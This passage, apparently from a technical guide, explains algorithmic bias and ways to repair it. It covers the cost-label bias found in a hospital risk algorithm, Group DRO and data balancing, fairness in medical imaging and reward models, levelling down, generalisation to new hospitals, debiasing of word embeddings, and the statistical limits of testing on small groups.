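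Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

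The researchers estimated how many Black patients missed out by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and its predictions were about right for both Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, costs were $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health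 system and doctors' prejudices. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

More data with the same label would not have helped. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient each have five chronic illnesses, and patients with claims like theirs cost $10,000 and $8,200 a year. A model with unlimited data would predict those amounts, and with a cut-off of $9,000 it would select only the White patient. Adding more Black patients to the training data would make the $8,200 estimate more precise but would not raise it. A lower cut-off for Black patients would select more of them, but it would still favour those on whom the health system already spends most.

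### Choosing a better label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each algorithm's scores.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
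|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients still accounted for almost as much of the avoidable costs, which matter most to a programme meant to prevent emergencies. All three labels would have seemed reasonable to a developer who looked only at predictive accuracy.

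Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses from each band of scores would have raised their share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health and costs, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

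This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, but the 84% comes from a trial on existing data, before any change to the product. Some of the improvement also follows from how it was measured, since the test counts chronic illnesses, which the new label partly predicts. Diagnoses may also be incomplete for people who rarely see a doctor. The Black patients at the hospital had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so a label based on diagnoses may retain some of the bias that costs had.

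A developer can look for this kind of problem before training anything. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing a diagram of what causes what. For the health-care algorithm, illness and access to care would each have an arrow to costs, and race would have an arrow to access. The diagram shows that costs can differ between equally ill people. Arrest records have a similar flaw as a label for crime, and so do supervisors' ratings as a label for how well people work.

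Hospitals often buy such tools and can't change the label themselves. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, writes that AI is spreading through health care faster than the governance needed to detect inequity. He urges hospital leaders to audit tools before buying them and demand transparency from vendors. Hospitals could start by asking vendors exactly what the score predicts.

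### Minimising the worst group's loss

Even with the right label, ordinary training can neglect a small group, because it minimises the average loss over all n examples:

average loss = (sum of the losses on all examples) / n

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces this with the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

worst-group loss = the largest value, over all groups g, of (sum of the losses in g) / n_g

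Suppose 90% of the examples come from one group and 10% from another. One model has a loss of 0.10 on the large group and 0.90 on the small one, so its average loss is 0.18. Another has losses of 0.25 and 0.30, for an average of 0.255. The first model has the lower average loss, which ordinary training minimises, while the second has the lower worst-group loss, which Group DRO minimises.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes the objective as preparing for the worst possible mix of groups. The mix in the training data may reflect accidents, such as which medical tests doctors ordered, and may change when the model is in use. The worst mix for any model consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so preparing for it means minimising that group's loss.

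Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted the method to large neural networks. Switching all the attention to the worst group at every step can make training unstable, so they gave each group a weight that changes gradually. In simplified form, each round of training has three steps:

1. Measure the loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
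3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

For example, take two groups with equal weights of 0.5, losses of 0.2 and 0.9, and a step size of 0.5. Multiplying the weights by exp(0.1) = 1.105 and exp(0.45) = 1.568 gives 0.553 and 0.784, and dividing these by their sum gives new weights of about 0.41 and 0.59. If the losses stayed the same, another round would make the weights 0.33 and 0.67. In practice the second group's loss should start to fall, so its weight would grow more slowly. The reweighting adds less than 5% to the training time.

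Group DRO can select a model that no fixed group weights would select. For example, three possible models might have losses on two groups of 0 and 1, 0.6 and 0.6, and 1 and 0. Group DRO would choose the middle one because it has the lowest loss on its worst-served group. But its weighted average loss is 0.6 whatever the weights, and one of the other two always has a weighted average of 0.5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar example to show that reweighting and Group DRO are not equivalent for neural networks.

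A group's loss may be high because its labels are wrong or its outcomes are hard to predict, and Group DRO will then keep adding weight to examples the model can't learn from. The other groups can get worse without affecting the objective, as long as none of them becomes the worst. Group DRO also can't correct a wrong label, so it would have done little for the health-care algorithm, whose cost predictions were already about right for both groups.

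### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

A large network can memorise its training data, including the few examples from small groups. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so Group DRO has no worst group to prioritise. Sagawa and colleagues found that networks with standard settings correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group, whichever objective they used, but often failed on new examples from the worst group.

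The solution is regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly. The two methods tested were penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as usual and stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples for three of the tasks used to test last-layer retraining.

| Task and settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
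| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Blond hair, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Blond hair, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Blond hair, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence task, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentence task, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone made ordinary training worse for the smallest groups in the two image tasks. A model that can't fit all its training data will make errors on some of it, and errors on a small group add the least to an average loss. The objective therefore matters most when the model can't fit everything. The stronger penalty did not help on the sentence task, so a developer may have to try more than one form of regularisation.

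Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the smallest group in Waterbirds lost 15.4 percentage points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 pictures and 0.03 for the group of 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

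### Simple balancing does nearly as well

Sagawa and colleagues also compared Group DRO with sampling every group equally often. Group DRO was 3 to 6 points better on the two image tasks and 13 points better on the sentence task. A later comparison by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, was less favourable to Group DRO. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and ran each five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

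| Method | Blond hair | Waterbirds | Sentence task | Abusive comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Sampling classes equally | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Sampling groups equally | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

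Group DRO's lead comes entirely from the sentence task. On the other three tasks, discarding examples averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Discarding was also seven times faster, because it left less data to train on, and it hardly depended on regularisation.

Balancing fails on the sentence task, where the model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Few of the sentences contain such words, so most of the data is harmless. But one of the six groups has only 1,521 examples, and cutting the others to that size would discard over 95% of the training set. Group DRO can discourage the model from relying on the misleading clue while keeping all the data. A developer should therefore work out how much data balancing would discard before choosing between the two methods.

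Ordinary training did much better here than in the earlier study, where it reached at most 47.8% on blond hair. Idrissi and colleagues probably got more from it by trying more settings. They also chose the best version of every model by its worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, Group DRO's average worst-group score fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, which is lower than ordinary training achieved when they chose by worst-group accuracy. How a developer picks the final model can therefore matter more than its training objective.

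Choosing a model requires group labels only for the validation data, so a team that can't afford to label 160,000 training photos may still be able to label a few thousand for validation.

### Medical images

The benchmarks above each have one known misleading clue, such as the background of a photo. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) tested whether such methods work on medical images, where a gap usually has a mix of causes. They trained over 7,000 models to compare ordinary training with ten methods for reducing bias, including Group DRO and resampling, on ten datasets of X-rays, scans and skin photos. They grouped patients by age, sex, race or skin type.

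No method was significantly better than ordinary training at helping the worst group, narrowing the gap or improving overall performance, either on images from the original source or on images from elsewhere. Choosing the model by its worst-group AUROC did significantly help the worst group, without a significant loss in overall performance, much as Idrissi and colleagues had found.

The methods may still be useful, because a test across ten datasets can miss a modest benefit, and a method may work on one dataset without working in general. Zong and colleagues think the methods failed because each addresses a single cause. Resampling, for example, corrects for a group having too few examples but not for errors in their labels, and a real dataset can have both problems.

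Averaging the model's weights from many points in training ranked highest for both worst-group and overall performance, though not by a significant margin. The method wasn't designed for fairness, but it tends to make models more robust in general. It sometimes helped the better-served group more, which could widen the gap between groups.

Whether that counts as a repair depends on how the model is used. Zong and colleagues suggest judging a diagnostic tool by how well it serves the worst-served group, since diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing from another. When patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds, they suggest giving more weight to the gap between groups. This second case includes the health-care algorithm, which rationed places in a programme.

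### Newer methods

Research since 2025 has improved on Group DRO in some tests, but it hasn't overturned these findings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports the highest worst-group accuracy among the methods it compares on four datasets, including Waterbirds and blond hair. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that a group's training examples may not represent the group well. Its method allows for this uncertainty and does better than Group DRO, especially when the data changes between training and use.

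*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reduces the need for group labels by training a second model to predict which group each example belongs to, using labels for only 3% to 15% of the validation data. The method outperformed five alternatives, although simple balancing was not one of them. If the result holds more widely, the method would help developers who can't label every example. But the predictions are likely to be least reliable for small groups, which supply few labelled examples.

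*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is the most relevant of these studies for a developer with little data. Earlier tests often had plenty of validation examples from the smallest groups. Delzer and Bender made these examples scarce, as they usually are in medicine, and found that choosing models and settings became unreliable. This weakens the case for relying on model selection.

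Methods that first examine what a model relies on in an image generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent method changes an image slightly to flip the model's decision, then adds such images to the training data to break the misleading pattern. So the best alternative to a new objective was again a change to the data. These results call for caution, however, because Bender also helped develop that method, and because the study applied Group DRO to models that were already biased, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

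Improving the worst group's performance doesn't always narrow the gap between groups either. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) cites some experiments in which the gap did not narrow and others in which measures such as equalised odds also improved. A developer who wants equal error rates should measure them directly.

### Reward models

The post-training of chatbots has its own version of the wrong label. Developers often show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer, then train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. Typically they assume that

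chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

so a difference of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score stands in for what users want, much as costs stood in for illness.

Reward models tend to score African American English lower. Mire and colleagues (2025), whom Haq and Saldías cite, found that the models were also 4% less accurate on average when judging texts in the dialect. Reinforcement learning can turn a small, consistent difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour.

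To see why, suppose a developer trains a chat model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two equally good answers, one in each dialect, but the reward model scores the African American English answer 0.2 points lower. With β = 0.1, the odds of that answer are multiplied by exp(−2), or 0.135, so its probability falls from 50% to 12%. Further training with the same reward model would only bring the chat model closer to this result. The developer would have to correct the reward model, for example by collecting more judgments from people who speak African American English.

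Rewarding a model for caution can create a different gap. Haq and Saldías gave two chat models more than 2,000 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others included an instruction written in dialect. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals. Using the dialect almost eliminated them, but the answers were more negative, particularly about politics and religion.

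Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training has taught the models to react to words that name a group. That is plausible, but they didn't test the training. Their dialect prompts were artificial and all began with the same short instruction, whose wording may account for some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that a developer who rewards refusals should check whether the model refuses some users more often than others for the same harmless request.

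### Whose preferences to optimise

Even an accurate reward model can underserve a minority if it learns from everyone's combined judgments. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and the developer must choose between two styles of answer.

| Style | Reward for the majority | Reward for the minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

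A model that maximises the average reward will always use style A, which is worthless to the minority. Some methods instead apply the idea behind Group DRO and maximise the reward of the group that gets least. Under that objective, the best mixture here would use style A a third of the time and style B otherwise. The majority's average reward would be 1/3 × 1.0 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the minority's would be 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

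The minority gains a lot, but the majority loses 0.4 points, and the average over all users falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A model that can adapt to what each user asks for can give the majority style A and the minority style B, for rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. A compromise is necessary only when everyone must get the same answer, as with a public notice or a rule about what the model will refuse. Before changing the objective, a developer should check whether letting users choose would solve the problem.

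Optimising for the worst-off group also requires knowing which group that is. The developer needs separate judgments from each group, and a small set is easy to overfit. Rewards are also hard to compare between groups, because the formula for preferences depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 points to every score for one group would leave its predicted preferences unchanged but could make another group look worst off. The developer has to put the scores on a common scale, for example by setting the original model's average reward to zero for each group. With that scale, the objective would favour the group that had gained least from post-training, even if another group had been worse served from the start.

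## Testing whether a repair holds

A repair can do well on the test it was designed for and still fail the people it was meant to help. Before accepting a repair, a developer should look at each group's errors as well as the gap between groups, test the model at a new site, and use a measure the repair did not target. Each test needs enough cases from the group the repair was meant to help, and the developer should test again after any later change to the model.

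### Each group's errors as well as the gap

Levelling down closes a gap without helping the worse-served group, so measuring the gap alone won't detect it. Suppose a developer tests a screening tool on 1,000 people with cancer from each of two groups, then tries three repairs.

| Version | Cancers found in group A | Cancers found in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 700 | 20 points |
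| Repair 1 | 680 | 680 | 0 points |
| Repair 2 | 800 | 800 | 0 points |
| Repair 3 | 910 | 820 | 9 points |

Only Repair 3 helps both groups, although it leaves the largest gap between them. Repairs 1 and 2 leave equal, smaller gaps, but Repair 1 misses 240 more cancers than the original, including 20 in group B, and Repair 2 finds 100 more in group B and 100 fewer in group A. The developer should also report false alarms, since a tool can find every cancer by flagging everyone.

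Many published methods behave like Repair 1. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) applied existing fairness methods to classifiers of celebrity photos. The gaps in results between men and women shrank, but every method made the classifiers less accurate for both groups.

Their explanation is that large networks memorise their training images, so a penalty on the training gap, like Group DRO, has almost nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes mostly from variance. Anything that makes the network worse overall can shrink that gap. At the extreme, a classifier that guesses at random has the same error rate for everyone.

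Zietlow and colleagues generated extra training images for whichever group had the worst results on held-out photos. With four groups (men and women, with and without the attribute), worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with two groups, worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true-positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have judged the repair a failure. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst group's error and collecting more data for that group.

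Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down follows from the way developers choose models. Developers usually require equal rates and then pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Equalising rates loses the least accuracy when it changes the model's least confident decisions in both groups. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level would mean overriding more confident decisions, which would lose more accuracy.

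Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed the gap by helping one group and hurting the other, as Repair 2 does, and the single figure usually used to report the gap did not show the loss. This is milder than what Zietlow and colleagues found, because one group gained. But in cancer screening, missing more cancers in White patients does not help Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate instead, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in every group, and letting any group exceed it, even if a gap remains.

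### A new site

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a gap that closes at one hospital stays closed at others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on other X-rays from the same collection and on five collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

The researchers trained models to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of disease. They grouped patients by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. For each combination of task and grouping, they tried six training methods with 12 settings and three random seeds. The methods included ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO and DANN. In DANN, a second classifier predicts the patient's group from the network's features, and training changes those features to make the predictions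 fail.

On the Boston data, the rate at which ordinary models missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping overall AUROC similar. This finding is compatible with the less encouraging result of Zong and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues sought the best models among many rather than a method that was reliably better across datasets.

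Even in Boston, models with smaller gaps in error rates when predicting "no disease" tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how well a predicted risk matches the real one. A doctor might then have to interpret a 30% risk differently for young and old patients.

Overall accuracy carried over well to the new sites, but fairness often did not. For each of the 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping, Yang and colleagues compared the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98, so models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were between 0 and 0.5, so a small gap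 in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere in only about half the cases.

A gap can open at a new site because the model's error rate rises more for one group than another. One model trained on the California X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. When the researchers tested it in Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

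The models whose features contained the least information about a patient's group held up best. Across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and grouping, choosing a model this way led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN, which deliberately removes this information, did best of the six methods. A developer with data from only one hospital can use the same rule. But these results are averages over overlapping models and datasets, and they don't guarantee a good result at any particular hospital. Removing information about sex could also do harm where sex affects the disease, as in breast cancer.

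### A measure the repair did not target

Developers often judge a repair by the measure they used to design it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed how misleading this can be for word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from text. One well-known set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

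Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its embedding's position along the direction from "she" to "he". Gonen and Goldberg examined two repairs that relied on this measure. One removed that direction from embeddings after training, except for words such as "mother". The other changed the training objective so that each embedding held most of its gender information in its last number, which a developer could then leave out.

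Such a repair can miss stereotypes stored outside the gender direction. Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, the first of which is its position along the gender direction. "Nurse" is (−0.8, −0.6), "receptionist" is (−0.7, −0.5) and "captain" is (0.7, 0.6). Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral by the chosen measure, but the second still places "nurse" close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

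The same thing happened in the real embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time after the repair to finished embeddings and 85.6% of the time with the changed objective, compared with about 50% for a random split. A classifier trained on some of the most biased words also identified the original association of others, with 88.9% accuracy after the repair to finished embeddings and 96.5% with the changed objective.

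These figures describe the most biased words, and information that a classifier can recover does not always cause harm. Still, a program that screens job applications could learn to favour words associated with men even if its data never included "he" or "she". The result for the changed objective also shows that a repair made during training is no safer if it targets the same narrow measure. There was a similar hidden bias in chat models whose output was positive about African Americans by name but harsh about their dialect.

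A repair for one group can also harm another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four repairs to ten language models, targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions. They measured all four kinds of stereotype each time. Reducing one kind of bias frequently increased another or made the model worse at telling sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. The test had only 78 items about religion, so small changes in that score could be due to chance.

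An average over several kinds of bias can hide such trade-offs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models preferred stereotyped text about gender and professions but anti-stereotyped text about race and religion. The two tendencies cancelled out, so the overall scores were near zero.

### Later fine-tuning, new tasks and compression

Repaired models are often fine-tuned again before people use them. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) tested whether a repair survives this. Their hate-speech classifiers, based on RoBERTa, tended to flag harmless sentences that mentioned groups such as Muslims. To fix this, they penalised the model during training if removing a group's name changed its prediction. They then replaced the model's last layer and fine-tuned the model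 on more posts from the same source, without the penalty.

The table shows results on two tests. The gap score adds up how far the false-positive rate for each group's name differs from the overall rate, so 0 is ideal.

| Classifier | Gap score | Harmless news sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned once, no repair | 21.5 | 31% |
| Fine-tuned twice, no repair | 17.7 | 25% |
| Repaired, then fine-tuned again | 10.0 | 19% |
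| Repaired in the final fine-tuning | 4.8 | 16% |

Part of the repair survived further training, but repairing the final model directly worked better. Results on new tasks were mixed. A repair for dialect bias carried over slightly to a second dataset of toxic tweets. But a model repaired on occupations and then trained to identify whom a pronoun refers to showed more gender bias than one trained only on the pronoun task. Freezing the repaired layers to protect them increased bias in two of the three transfers that Jin and colleagues tried.

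Steed and colleagues had less success than Jin and colleagues with repairs made before fine-tuning, perhaps because they adjusted the base model's embeddings, while Jin and colleagues retrained the network on a real task. Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, found that a repaired model usually relearned some bias from later training data, though less when the dataset was small. At best, its fine-tuned versions scored about as well as the repaired model itself.

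One way to avoid this is to repair the model after fine-tuning it. *GRADIEND* (2025) reports that GPT-2 lost its repair when it was fine-tuned afterwards, but kept it when the fine-tuning came first, sometimes with slightly worse task performance. Some methods may also produce longer-lasting repairs than others. The effects of *RobustDebias* (2026) stayed fairly steady even when the later fine-tuning used a much larger dataset.

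Fine-tuning can also change a bias score by itself. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes tests of three language models fine-tuned on repaired text. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the repair. A developer should therefore fine-tune a second copy of the model on the unrepaired text and compare the two.

A repair may not hold in a new task even if the model is adapted only with a prompt, which changes no weights. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found strong correlations between models' original biases and their biases after prompting. None of the prompt-based repairs it tested worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

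Many developers also compress models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 compressed versions. On one test, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the overall score did not change significantly. If 100 answers in 1,000 become biased and 100 become unbiased, the score stays the same, but the errors affect different people. An automatic judge rated the answers on that test, so some of the switches may be the judge's mistakes. However, 13% to 14% of answers also switched on two multiple-choice tests.

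The changes also differed between groups. Across the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. Storing weights in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently safer. Hua and colleagues found no general trend towards more or less bias, whereas Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found a slight increase in stereotypes and unfairness in generated text, especially with heavy compression. Since the direction of the change is hard to predict, the developer should test the compressed version that people will use and compare its answers one by one with those of the original model.

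### What 50 test cases can show

If a model gets 40 of a group's 50 test cases right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but its true accuracy could easily be 70% or 88%. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of cases. This gives 69% to 91%. The table uses Wilson's method, a refinement that is more reliable for small groups.

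| Test cases | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

Fifty cases are enough to detect a severe failure. A score of 40 out of 50 rules out guessing between two answers. But even a perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of almost 6%.

Fifty cases are rarely enough to confirm a modest improvement from a repair. Suppose the model got 35 of 50 cases right before the repair and 40 of 50 different cases right afterwards. The measured gain is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 27. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 80%, the developer would need about 290 cases in each test.

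Testing both versions on the same cases helps because the developer can ignore the cases where nothing changed. If five wrong answers became right and no right ones became wrong, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about one time in 16, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. The repair of skin-cancer classifiers was tested on even fewer cases, with about ten cancers on dark skin in each test set.

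With so few cases, the verdict can depend on where the burden of proof lies. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who assumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes the opposite. If the required accuracy is 85%, a score of 40 out of 50 satisfies the optimist, because the true accuracy could be as high as 89%, but not the pessimist, because it could be as low as 71%. (These limits are slightly narrower than those in the table because each person tests in only one direction.) For a tool that could miss cancers, the pessimist's standard makes more sense, since otherwise a developer could pass by testing very few people from the group.

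Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Hua and colleagues found that 17.8% of the bias scores had changed significantly after compression, but this fell to 11.4% when they corrected for the number of tests.

Groups defined by several traits at once, such as older Black women, can be smaller still. Developers often leave them out or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide results for the people the repair was meant to help. *meval* (2025), a free toolbox, reports a confidence interval with every result and uses a different method for the AUROC of groups of 50 or fewer. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test cases, is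 unreliable for extremely small groups. It proposes a test that adapts to the group's size.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses information from other groups to estimate a model's performance on a small one. In its experiments, this was much more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, even for groups with fewer than 25 cases. But if a model fails older Black women in a way that it doesn't fail older people or Black women in general, using data from those broader groups could hide the failure. To detect it, the developer would have to find more test cases from older Black women.
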